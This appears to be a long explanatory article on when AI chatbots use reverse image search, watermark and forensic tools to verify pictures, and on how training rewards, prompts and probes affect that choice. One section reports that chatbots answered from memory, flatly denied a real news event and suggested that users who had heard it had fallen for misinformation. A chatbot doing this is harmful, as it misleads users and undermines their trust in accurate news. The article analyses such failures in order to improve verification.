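| Best verdict if it finds none | Real | Real |
| Average cost without the test | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Average cost with the test | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| Saving, before the cost of the call | 2.2 | 7.4 |

The test is worth more than three times as much to the second user, who might be a bank employee checking identity photos.

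Now suppose the chance beforehand is 50%. A negative test lowers it only to about 30%, still above the second user's limit of 17%. That user would treat the picture as AI-made whatever the test found, so running the test would waste a call. A check has no value for a decision if none of its possible results would change that decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for AI agents that check stored information before acting on it. The second user needs a stronger check, such as a search for an original published before image generators existed.

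Users rarely tell a chatbot which mistake would be worse for them. In one test, Yamin and colleagues left out how bad one or both mistakes would be, and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave its probability, identified the missing information and made no decision. A chatbot can similarly report what it found and how strong the evidence is, without labeling the image "real" or "fake".

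### The price of uploading a picture

A reverse image search sends the picture to another company. This hardly matters for a news photo, but it can matter a lot for a medical scan, a picture of someone's child, or an intimate image that an abuser has threatened to publish.

What happens to the picture depends on the service. TinEye promises to delete an uploaded image as soon as it has displayed the results. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, Google saves images from searches, including those made with Google Lens, if the search history, which users can turn off, and the "Save media" option are both on. Google also uses saved history to train generative AI models and has human reviewers look at some of it, according to its *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. It promises to disconnect the data from the user's account first,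 and to ask permission before sharing images with reviewers for model improvement.

Those settings apply to people who search while signed in to their own accounts. When a chatbot runs the search, the developer's contract with the search company probably governs what happens to the picture, and the user may never see that contract.

The model should count this loss of privacy against the call. If the user values that privacy at 60, searching for the photo's source in the first example is no longer worthwhile, because a gain of 55 minus a total loss of 61 is −6. The model can't know how much the user values privacy, so it should ask before uploading any part of a private picture. It can also start with a check that runs on the developer's own server, such as reading the metadata, or search using only a cropped part of the background that shows no people.

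### Which check for which question

For most questions, a model doesn't need to estimate all these quantities from scratch. A developer can work out the usual answer for each kind of question in advance and give the model a table like this one:

| Question | First check | What a positive result settles | What an empty result means | When to answer directly or decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the picture show? | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Answer directly if the object or landmark is well known |
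| Did AI make or edit it? | Watermark test and Content Credentials | An AI tool processed at least part of it, or a named signer made a statement about it | Very little, since many AI images carry no mark | If no check is available, give an opinion by eye and label it as one |
| Did someone alter part of it? | A detector built for that kind of edit | Nothing alone, but it shows where to look | Little, especially for a re-saved copy | Decline to give a verdict if suitable detectors disagree |
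| Did anyone publish it before? | Reverse image search | The picture existed by the date of the page | Little, unless newspapers would have run it | Don't answer from memory |
| When was it taken? | Reverse image search, then metadata if the user has the original file | The latest possible date, or the date the camera recorded | The date is still open | Give a season or decade if the picture clearly shows one |
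| Where was it taken? | Reverse image search, then a map comparison | The exact spot, if distinctive features match | The location is still a guess | Name a famous landmark directly; refuse to locate a private person |
| Who took it? | Reverse image search for a credited copy | Whom the publisher credited | The photographer is unknown | Never guess a name |
| Does the caption fit? | Whichever check of date, place or event is cheapest | One clear contradiction shows that the caption is false | The caption is unconfirmed | Answer directly if the picture plainly contradicts it |

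How much an empty reverse image search shows depends on the engine. TinEye doesn't normally index pictures from Facebook, Instagram or Twitter, so an empty result there shows almost nothing about a photo that has circulated only on social media. TinEye also warns that it doesn't typically find different pictures of the same subject, so a search with one photo of a flooded street would probably not find another taken from the opposite pavement.

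Suppose a user uploads a screenshot of the flood photo, captioned "Porto, yesterday", and asks, "is this real?" The user mostly wants to know whether Porto flooded, so the last row of the table applies. The photo shows a public street in what may be a news event, so uploading it poses little privacy risk, and the word "yesterday" is enough reason to search. The model runs a reverse image search and finds three news pages, the oldest from three years ago.

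That one call shows the caption is false. The pages also name the town in northern Italy and credit a press photographer, so a map comparison would add almost nothing. Neither the screenshot's metadata nor a watermark test could change the verdict on the caption. The model can stop and answer: "This is a real photo, but it doesn't show Porto yesterday. A news site published it three years ago as a picture of a flood in northern Italy. Here is the page, which also credits the photographer."

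If the search had found nothing, the model would next search for news or weather reports from Porto, which takes about as little effort and might show that the caption is false. If that didn't, the model would try a second image search engine and then look for the street on a map. If those checks also failed, it should tell the user that it found no earlier copy and couldn't confirm the place, and ask whether the person who posted the photo can supply the original file.

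## Do models call tools when they need them?

The model needed a reverse image search to get the flood photo right. In controlled tests, models often call tools for questions they can answer alone and often answer from memory when they need a tool. Most of these tests used text questions, so the results may not apply to how chatbots check pictures.

### Ten attempts without a tool

One model may need a tool for a question that another can answer alone, so researchers have to measure need separately for each model. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) asked each model every question ten times without a tool, and counted the tool as needed if the model got the question wrong at least once. It then asked again with a tool available and recorded whether the model called it.

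The test covered four small open models, 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, and 817 factual questions with a search tool. Depending on the model, behaviour didn't match need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Their counts also give the share of calls in each situation:

| Model and task | Tool needed | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch |
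|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 14% | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 26% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 21% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, facts | 31% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 41% | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 28% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 52% | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts | 27% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

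Qwen3-8B overused the calculator on arithmetic, with 1,526 unnecessary calls and only 140 missed ones. On factual questions it underused search, with 108 unnecessary calls and 146 missed ones. On the measures used earlier for portraits, its sensitivity to its own need (*d′*) was about 0.8 on arithmetic and 0.5 on facts, and its criterion (*c*) was −0.3 on arithmetic and +0.7 on facts. So it was somewhat worse at telling when it needed a search, but the larger difference was that it went from a bias toward calling the tool to a bias against it. An instruction to use tools more often would probably improve its results on facts but worsen them on arithmetic.

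In seven of the eight rows, the mismatch is larger than the share of questions that needed a tool, so a model that never called a tool would have scored better there. This is partly a weakness of the measure, which counts a wasted calculation as heavily as a missed search, although a missed search usually does more harm. The definition of need is also strict, because one wrong answer in ten attempts is enough for a question to count as needing a tool. A question that a model gets right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of being counted this way. Even when a model did need a tool, a search might not have found the answer.

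### Recognising the need and acting on it

A model might skip a tool because nothing in its processing indicates a need, or because something does but has no effect on what it does next. Cheng and colleagues tried to separate these causes using the models' hidden states:

1. They recorded the hidden state *h* just before the model began its answer. It is a long list of numbers.
2. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from *h* whether the ten attempts had shown a need. The probe learns a list of weights *w* and a number *b*, and predicts a need when *w*·*h* + *b* is above zero.
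3. They trained a second probe on the same hidden states to predict whether the model would call the tool.
4. For each question, they compared the actual need, the first probe's prediction and the model's action.

If the first probe is right but the model does the opposite, the error arises between recognising whether a tool is needed and acting on that. This was by far the most common kind of error on both tasks in the two models traced this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It often occurred even when the first probe's prediction was almost certain.

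The two probes' weights suggest why. In the model's last layers, at the point where it starts its answer, the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was close to zero, so the pattern that indicates a need for a tool there is nearly unrelated to the pattern that precedes a call. The same was true of Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, with similarities of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on facts.

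However, a probe can find information that the model itself never uses. On arithmetic, it may only detect that an expression is long, since long expressions are usually harder. On factual questions, which are closer than arithmetic to asking who took a photo, the hidden states seem to contain only a modest sign that the model needs a tool. When the researchers forced Qwen3-8B to follow the first probe on new questions, its mismatch fell from 42% to 9% on arithmetic, but only from 30% to 20% on facts. Never searching would have given a mismatch of about 26% on facts.

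The results were worse when the researchers asked each model to state whether it needed a tool before it answered. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for all 817 factual questions and then made no calls, although it had needed search for 28% of them. The question also changed what the models did. Qwen3-8B reversed its decision about using the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems. A developer therefore can't find out how a chatbot normally behaves by asking it whether it would check a picture.

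### More knowledge, but no fewer calls

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured knowledge on a finer scale. They had each model answer a set of maths problems 1,024 times without tools, and used the share of right answers to measure how well it could solve each problem alone. They sorted the problems into 11 groups by that share, then had the models answer each problem eight times with the option of running Python code for calculations.

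The number of tool calls stayed roughly level as the models' unaided scores rose, whereas a model that called tools according to need would have made fewer. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on those it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on problems they solved less than 20% of the time.

The unnecessary calls could also lower accuracy. Gemini 3's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 98.0% without Python to 86.5% with it. Zeng and colleagues think the extra text from the calls interfered with its reasoning.

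Some results in the study don't fit this pattern. On competition problems, Gemini 3 averaged 1.9 Python calls on those it usually solved without Python and 3.8 on the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 3.1 and 5.5. Both models used Python more where they needed it more, though this may be because harder problems take more steps.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that models overuse tools because they underestimate what they know and because training usually rewards only a correct final answer, with no penalty for tool calls. Without a penalty, *c* is zero in the previous section's rule, so a call is worth making whenever it raises the chance of being right, even slightly.

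The first explanation rests mostly on the models' behaviour, and a habit of calling Python for maths would produce the same level rate of calls. It also doesn't fit the skipped calls, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to models wrongly treating a problem as solved. To account for both, models would have to underestimate themselves where they know most and overestimate themselves where they know least. It seems simpler to suppose that their calls depend only weakly on any estimate of what they know. Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic results also suggest this, because Qwen3-8B's hidden states contained a usable sign of when it needed a tool, but it often didn't act on it. Zeng and colleagues did reduce calls by training models to prefer solutions with fewer calls, but that would probably work whatever the cause.

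The second explanation has better evidence. When training rewarded only correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B's tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem, and they fell again once each call carried a small penalty. A comparison between models is less convincing. Models trained with such rewards made 65% more calls on the easier school problems than other open models, but ReTool-32B alone accounts for nearly all of the difference.

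Models may underuse tools because they don't check wrong answers that they produce with high confidence, as probably happened when chatbots mistook Pope Leo XIV for Francis. The lack of a penalty for tool calls can't explain underuse. Without a penalty, a model should call a tool where it is least able to answer correctly without one, because the call is most likely to help there.

### Chatbots that could have searched

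On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 am Eastern time, Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why. It used the free, default versions of the first three because most people have those, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

ChatGPT denied that the US had captured Nicolás Maduro. Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that it answered, "That didn't happen," and suggested sensational headlines and social media misinformation as reasons for the confusion. Perplexity also denied the capture, while Claude and Gemini got it right. According to Wired's report, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first said it had no record of such an event as of January 2025, when its training data ended.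 It then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model's training data stops at a certain date, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. The Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the answers probably differed because ChatGPT searched only the second time.

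One repeat on a later day is weak evidence, but Claude's answer on the same morning supports the argument. Claude's training data also ended long before the event, and a search was enough to correct it. CJR argues that when a company advertises live search, failing to search on a plain question about current events is a product defect. That seems fair, since users can't tell which questions will trigger a search. Both chatbots did further harm by suggesting that people who had heard true news had fallen for misinformation.

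Pictures of the capture raised the same problem. According to EBU's *Dispatch*, a fake photo of Maduro in custody spread, and fact-checkers exposed it with a SynthID watermark test hours before the White House released a real one. A chatbot with that test could have told users that AI had generated or edited the picture, even if a web search found no article about it yet.

### Is the model or the product at fault?

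A model can skip a check that its product offers, or the product can prevent the check. According to CJR, chatbots don't search for every question because live search takes computing power and slows answers. Automated routing systems decide when to search, and the companies don't disclose how. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the question received less computing power and so may have been answered from old data, in which case better judgment by the model might not have helped.

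Sometimes the product has no suitable tool, as was probably the case when Gemini accepted the Kashmir protest picture. Missing tools and unused tools need different remedies. More training won't supply a missing watermark test, and adding a reverse image search won't help much if the model rarely calls it.

A developer can often tell the two causes apart by sending the same picture and question directly to the same model, with the tool always available and no router. If the model runs the check, the product was probably the cause. If it still answers by eye, the cause is more likely the model or the developer's description of the tool.

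The software around a model, including the tools it offers, can greatly affect how well the model performs. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on six sets of questions that require searching with images and text. It averaged 35.2% without tools and 33.5% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In their own system, which offers image search and keeps earlier results available for later steps, the same model averaged 47.5%. The two systems offer different tools, so the gap doesn't measure how well GPT-6 Luna decides when to call one.

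Checks became easier to obtain in 2026 through OpenAI's Content Provenance API and Google's SynthID Detector, which opened to the public. But neither guarantees that a chatbot will check a picture when a user asks about it. None of the companies seems to have published its rules for when a chatbot searches, and nobody seems to have publicly repeated the Maduro test on a later event, so we can't say whether ChatGPT or Perplexity would do better today.

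### How much of this applies to images?

The controlled studies apply only partly to image verification. Cheng and colleagues used small open models with a calculator and a text search. Zeng and colleagues included leading commercial models, but only for maths with Python, and they warn that their findings may not apply to search engines. No published study seems to have measured how well models' calls to reverse image search, provenance checks or forensic detectors match their need for them.

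The closest evidence on image search comes from *MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 311 questions about pictures, such as which match a frame of sports footage comes from. In one setting, the model received ready-made summaries of an image search. In another, it chose its own text and image searches. On 23 of the 94 easy questions, OpenAI's o3 was right with the summaries but wrong when it chose its own searches. The researchers inspected ten of these failures and found that o3 had not run an image search in nine. It seemed to treat its own reading of the picture as good enough.

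The fall in o3's score on the easy questions, from 64% to 54%, is weak evidence of underuse. The researchers had labelled a question "easy" partly because o3 or Gemini could answer it from an image search alone, which favoured the summaries. When o3 chose its own searches, it also correctly answered about 14 easy questions that it had missed with the summaries, and its score on the whole test rose from 19.3% to 36.0%. The nine logs are better evidence, though there are few of them. In them, o3 skipped a search whose results had led it to the right answer in the other setting.

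Models also tend to search for words when they could search with the image. After zooming in on part of a picture, o3 ran an image search on that part only 18 times out of 627, compared with 34 out of 134 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a picture contained text, both usually read it and searched for the words. An older open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost never used image search before further training, according to *M³Searcher* (2026). The chatbots in the Tow Center's photo test also tended to search for words instead of using the image. A count of all searches would not reveal this problem, because a model can search many times without ever running an image search.

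Zhou and colleagues found more signs of underuse. They had another model, Kimi K3, review 9,893 failed attempts by the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B and name the main cause of each failure. On questions that called for visual search and research, a missing tool call was the most common cause, accounting for 49% of failures. Kimi K3's labels matched human labels on 92 of 100 sampled failures. But the review covered only failures, so it can't show how often Qwen3-VL-8B made unnecessary calls and still got the answer right.

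### Looking closer and looking things up

Other studies of images find the opposite problem. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models trained to use tools often call them on more than 80% or 90% of questions, even when the picture alone is enough. In an example from *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model asked to name the material of a glove wrote code that only reloaded and displayed the same picture, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

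Guo and colleagues examined two such models, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to edit pictures or make calculations. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93% were also solved by either DeepEyesV2 with its tools forbidden or a similar model trained without them. For Thyme, the figure was 96%. These figures slightly overstate what a single model can do without tools, because a problem counted if either of the two solved it. Still, when DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the call changed its answer from wrong to right in 9.3% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.4%.

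These tools mostly help a model look more closely at a picture it already has. An image search can supply facts that aren't in the picture, so skipping a search may hurt accuracy much more than skipping a crop. *RACE* (2026) withheld the results of a trained search agent's image searches, and the agent's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 51.5% to 36.1%. The drop is good evidence that the results were useful, but it doesn't show whether the agent searched at the right times.

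The number of tool calls is a poor guide to how well a model uses tools. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tests whether models can find small details in crowded pictures. GPT-5.4 cropped the image often without a matching gain in accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from fewer crops. One large Qwen model made few calls and gained little, perhaps because it stopped too early.

There is evidence that models need forensic tools, but not on whether they call them when needed. In *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (2025), GPT-4.1 recognised only 13% of tampered images by eye and 66% with tools. But the share of authentic images it correctly cleared fell from 96% to 70%, so a model that always followed the tools would wrongly accuse many more photographers. The published scores don't show whether GPT-4.1 could have told in advance which images needed the tools.

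Cheng and colleagues' method could test whether models call tools when they need them. Researchers would ask a model about each picture ten times without tools, then once with a reverse image search, a watermark test and a detector available. They would also need to record whether the right tool could have settled the question.

The results would probably vary with the type of question. The chatbots in the Tow Center's test rarely traced a news photo, even with web search. By the ten-attempt definition, nearly every such photo would need a tool, so nearly all mistakes would be failures to call one. Unnecessary calls are more likely with photos of famous landmarks, or with portraits that a strong model judges well by eye.

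## How can a model be trained to defer to tools?

The simplest way to make a chatbot check a picture is to take the decision away from the model. A developer can write a rule into the application that runs a reverse image search whenever someone asks who took a photo, or whenever a caption contains a word like "yesterday", and gives the model the results before it answers. Developers can also leave the decision to the model and try to improve it with prompts, worked examples and rewards, but the results so far are mixed.

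### Rules and prompts

The model can't skip a check that a rule forces, but the rule also runs the check when it adds nothing, as with a photo of the Eiffel Tower, and misses questions the developer didn't foresee. The cost is usually minor. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, put the price of live Google searches at $0.50 per 1,000, so a million forced searches would cost about $500. Delay, privacy and misleading results are better reasons not to force a search on every picture.

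Developers can also put an instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. This is easier than writing rules into the application, but it works less well. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* compares five such instructions on 2,250 text tasks with six open models. Asking the models to use tools "only if necessary" reduced tool calls by only 0.06 per task. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls by 0.46 per task, but accuracy fell by 8.4 points overall and by 11.1 points on the hard tasks, where the models needed tools most. The second instruction mainly made the models less likely to call tools, but not much better at recognizing when they needed one.

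Telling a model to use tools can also backfire. In a separate test, a small Qwen3 model made 802 searches on 250 questions that each required several facts. When the prompt made tool use mandatory, it made only 367 searches, and its accuracy did not change. Perhaps the model took one search as enough to satisfy the instruction. A developer who writes "always verify images" might similarly get one search on a picture that needed three.

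### Learning from examples

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce example conversations, so some examples need to show it answering directly or declining, or it will learn only how to call tools. *When2Call* (2025) provides training data and a test for four choices: answering, calling a tool, asking the user a question, and admitting to being unable to help. In one set of results, a model called a tool in 1,009 of the 1,062 cases where it should have asked for missing information. The equivalent mistake in image verification is running a metadata reader on a screenshot instead of asking for the original file. Training on the examples helped, especially when the model learned to prefer better responses over worse ones rather than only copying good ones.

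Because models differ in what they need to look up, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes training each model on its own results. The researchers had the model attempt 900 tasks without tools. When it succeeded, they used its direct answer as the training example, and when it failed, they used a conversation in which it called the tool.

This training raised accuracy by two to three points in three models, but it reduced tool calls in only one of them, by 18%. After training on 6,000 examples, one model called tools slightly more often than before, possibly because most of the text in an example shows how to carry out a solution and only a few words show the decision whether to call a tool. The researchers caution that other training methods might work better.

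Copying a stronger model may also teach a smaller one to skip searches it needs. In *MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 8,000 GPT-4o conversations about pictures did worse on all five test sets than the same model trained by trial and error on 5,000 questions. On one of those sets, GPT-4o answered 41.7% of questions correctly without searching and the small model only 20.3%, so GPT-4o would have answered some questions directly that the small model needed to search for.

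### A reward that teaches the wrong habit

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts each question several times, a formula scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding only right answers encourages the model to overuse tools, as Zeng and colleagues found, so developers often lower the score for each tool call.

Suppose a model is right 92% of the time alone and 97% of the time with a check. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each call costs 0.1. On average, skipping the check earns 0.92 and running it earns

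0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87.

Training therefore teaches the model to skip the check, even though the check would cut its error rate from 8% to 3%. Over 100 questions, skipping it saves 100 tool calls but leads to five more mistakes. That may be acceptable when the model is naming flowers, but not when it is telling an editor whether a war photo is authentic.

One remedy is to penalise errors more heavily. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, skipping the tool scores 0.92 − 0.32 = 0.60 on average and using it scores 0.97 − 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.75, so training favours the check. With a 0.1-point deduction for each check, any penalty above 1 point is enough to make checking score higher. The developer can also set a higher penalty for calling a real photo fake than for calling a fake photo real, or the reverse.

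A smaller penalty for tool use is a less reliable remedy, because many training methods compare each attempt with others on the same question and then divide by the spread of the scores. Yan and colleagues argue in *Act Wisely* that this makes a small penalty useless against overuse. If half the attempts are right, the spread is about 0.5, so after the division a right answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one, while a penalty of 0.01 makes a difference of only 0.02.

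Their argument doesn't hold when every attempt in a group is right. The attempts then differ only in the penalty for calling the tool, and the division magnifies that difference however small it is. At 92% accuracy, a group of eight attempts is entirely right about half the time, so even a tiny penalty could teach the model to skip the check. A larger penalty for errors wouldn't help in those groups because they contain no errors. It seems safer not to penalize tool calls that the developer wants.

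### Charging only for unnecessary calls

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether each tool call is necessary. The judge is given the question and the proposed call, and the model being trained loses half a point if the judge finds the call unnecessary.

The judge's penalty was meant to correct a habit that ordinary rewards can create. Researchers trained a model on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, rewarding only right answers, and attached an irrelevant tag resembling a web index number to every factual question. When they later added the tag to school maths problems, the rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. With the penalty, it stayed at 0.2%. Similarly, if most of the training photos that needed a search had captions, a model trained on pictures might learn to search whenever it sees a caption.

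The judge's penalty wouldn't necessarily fix the 92% example, though. Yang and colleagues define a call as necessary if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it. A judge would probably classify the check as unnecessary for a model with 92% accuracy, making the penalty five times as large as before. For verification, the judge would need a different definition, such as counting a call as necessary if it could expose an error or provide evidence for the user.

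Other methods directly measure whether the model needs a tool. Before training ProMMSearchAgent, Yan and colleagues had the untrained model attempt each of 6,549 questions about news pictures eight times without tools. They labelled a question "tool-free" if any attempt was right and "tool-required" if all eight were wrong. During training, a right answer earned 0.7 points, a decision about tool use that matched the label earned 0.2, and correct formatting earned 0.1.

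These labels overstate what the model can do without tools. A model that is right only a quarter of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so the question would probably count as tool-free. Searching on such a question is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than 29 percentage points (0.2 / 0.7). Cheng and colleagues' definition, which counts a tool as needed if the model fails even once in ten attempts, would be safer for verification.

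*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) instead penalizes tool calls only above a limit based on the known solution to a task. If that solution takes four calls, the model can make six without penalty. The model gets the full reward for making no call when none is appropriate. *ToolVision* (2026) compares attempts with and without tools, and adds a bonus for successful tool use only on questions where attempts without tools rarely succeed. Other questions carry no bonus, but the model is penalized only for calls beyond a set number.

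Applied to the example, these approaches give different results:

| Reward | Skip the check | Run the check | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | 0.92 | 0.97 | Checking |
| 1 for a right answer, minus 0.1 per call | 0.92 | 0.87 | Skipping |
| 1 for a right answer, or 0.9 after a call | 0.92 | 0.87 | Skipping |
| 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 per call | 0.60 | 0.75 | Checking |
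| 1 for a right answer, minus 0.5 if a judge finds the call unnecessary | 0.92 | 0.47 | Skipping |
| 0.7 for a right answer, plus 0.2 for matching a "tool-free" label | 0.84 | 0.68 | Skipping |
| 1 for a right answer, with a charge only beyond the budget | 0.92 | 0.97 | Checking |

The budget works well here, but someone has to know in advance how many tool calls a good investigation takes. A developer could set the budget from past fact checks, for instance by allowing three calls where a fact-checker needed two.

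*Act Wisely* describes another approach, which scores accuracy and the number of tool calls separately. It compares the number of calls only among right answers, so a wrong answer gets no credit for using few. The resulting model, Metis, used tools in about 2% of cases, compared with 98% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and was also more accurate. That is a good result for questions where the tools add little. But because the method always favours the right answer with the fewest calls, a lucky guess about a photo's source would score better than an answer with a link to the original.

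Some rewards can also discourage models from using tools on hard questions. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) deducts half a point, before weighting, when a model zooms in on a picture and still answers wrongly, but makes no such deduction when it answers wrongly without zooming. A similar rule for reverse image search would make the model reluctant to search for obscure photos, where searches often fail but judging by eye is even worse.

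### Three systems trained on images

Three systems apply these methods to images. MMSearch-R1 learned when to search the web, using either the image or a text query. ForenAgent, described in *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics*, learned to run 12 forensic analyses, such as filters for noise and compression. In *EvoGuard*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose among published detectors and weigh their results.

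| | MMSearch-R1 (2025) | ForenAgent (2025) | EvoGuard (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
| Training data | 5,000 questions about pictures, about 3,400 of which needed a search | A collection of 100,000 images, with about 200,000 examples from GPT-4.1 | 8,000 images labelled real or fake |
| Reward | Right answer (worth 10% less after a search) and format | Right label, format and a prescribed way of using tools | Right label, format and enough written analysis |
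| Result | 54.6% accuracy | 89.5% accuracy | 92.7% balanced accuracy |
| Baseline | 51.6% for the untrained model with two forced searches | 79.7% for the same model trained without tools | 92.0% for the best single detector |

None of these rewards directly measured whether the model had chosen the right tool.

MMSearch-R1 made about a third fewer searches than its baseline. It used 88.5% of the searches it was allowed on questions about recent news, but only 42.5% on general factual questions, so it adapted to the material. When Wu and colleagues removed either the 10% discount or the balance between questions that did and didn't need a search, the model soon searched almost every time. The three-point gain in accuracy doesn't show that choosing when to search is better than always searching, because the baseline model had no training, and training also improved the model's results when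 it had to search every time.

The discount may have done some harm. When Yan and colleagues trained their own model with the same discount, it averaged 47.7% over five test sets, compared with 52.8% with their need labels. They describe the discounted model as "tool-shy". But a version with neither the discount nor the labels averaged 52.6%, so nearly all the improvement came from dropping the discount. The labels mainly reduced tool use, and only slightly, from nearly all questions to 89%. Giving the labels slightly more weight lowered the average to 49.5%, so such systems' accuracy seems quite sensitive to the exact reward.

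This kind of training takes many searches. ProMMSearchAgent's training involved more than 100,000 attempts, far more than a free reverse image search allows. Yan and colleagues therefore saved the image search results for every picture in advance and used an offline copy of Wikipedia for text searches. This made the tool calls 13 times faster but lowered accuracy by about two points after one round of training. The trained model could still use Google's live text search.

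ForenAgent was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate GPT-4.1's forensic investigations, using only those that reached the right label and, for tampered images, named the altered object. Reinforcement learning then gave it extra reward for running a forensic analysis before zooming in, making valid tool calls, cropping the image, and analysing the cropped part. There was no penalty per call, but the model could make at most seven. It settled on about three calls for synthetic images and four for tampered ones, where it also had to find the altered area.

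Both training stages improved accuracy. It was 78.7% without the imitation stage, 81.4% without reinforcement learning, and 83.8% without the points for tool use. Training also made the model much less likely to flag authentic images as tampered. ForenAgent cleared 95.3% of authentic images, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4.1 with the same tools, and it also recognised more of the tampered ones. But these test images came from much the same generators and photo collection as the training images. On a separate test set, ForenAgent scored 83.1%, compared with 78.5% for the best competing detector.

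ForenAgent earns its points for tool use by following a fixed procedure, so those points can't help it learn when forensic analysis is pointless. It can earn them even if it gives the wrong label, and even on the flood photo, where no forensic analysis could expose the false caption.

EvoGuard's reward depended mainly on the final label. The model received a short description of each detector's strengths and weaknesses and when to trust it over the others. It could call several detectors, compare their results and then call more. With three detectors, it reached a balanced accuracy of 80.7%, about five points above the best of them. Adding a much stronger detector, MIRROR, raised this to 92.7%, but MIRROR alone scored 92.0%.

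Zhu and colleagues also tested the agent with only one detector call per picture. Its scores on the three test sets almost matched MIRROR's, so it had probably learned to pick MIRROR nearly every time. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that the agent can choose the right detector for each picture. Training still clearly helped, since the same model with the same four detectors scored only 76.2% without it. Running all four on every picture gave 89.9%, so choosing among them worked better than always using all of them.

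EvoGuard can also use new detectors without further training. Zhu and colleagues added detectors that the agent hadn't used in training, with only a general description of each, and its accuracy rose in every combination they tried.

### Steering the model with a probe

A developer can also influence a model's decisions without retraining it. Cheng and colleagues found that a model's hidden states can indicate a need for a tool even when the model doesn't act on it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes a way to use that signal:

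1. Researchers record which of the 900 training tasks the model gets wrong without tools.
2. They train a probe to predict those failures from the model's hidden state just before it answers.
3. On a new task, the probe estimates the chance that the model needs a tool.
4. If the chance is below a chosen threshold, software starts the model's answer with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question."
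5. The model continues from there, and it can still do the opposite.

Training the probe takes seconds, and using it adds less than a millisecond per task. Across six models, it reduced tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. The prompt that described tools as expensive reduced calls by about as much but lowered accuracy almost five times as much. The probe's effect on accuracy varied widely by model. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7%, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B gained about five points.

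For verification, a developer would choose a low threshold, so that the model answers directly only when the probe strongly indicates that it can. With a threshold of 0.1, one Qwen3 model made slightly more tool calls than usual, and its accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.1%. With a threshold of 0.9, it made less than a third as many calls as usual, but its accuracy fell to 74.7%.

The probe was less reliable on factual questions where the model could search the web, which are closer to questions about a photo's source. On six sets of these questions, it ranked a question that needed a search above one that didn't 64% to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for the same model on the original tasks. It still cut searches by about half on some sets without losing accuracy, but on one set of ordinary search queries, its best result cut searches by only 6% and lowered accuracy by nearly three points.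 The tests didn't include images, and the method requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies don't normally expose through an API.

### Training a model to decline

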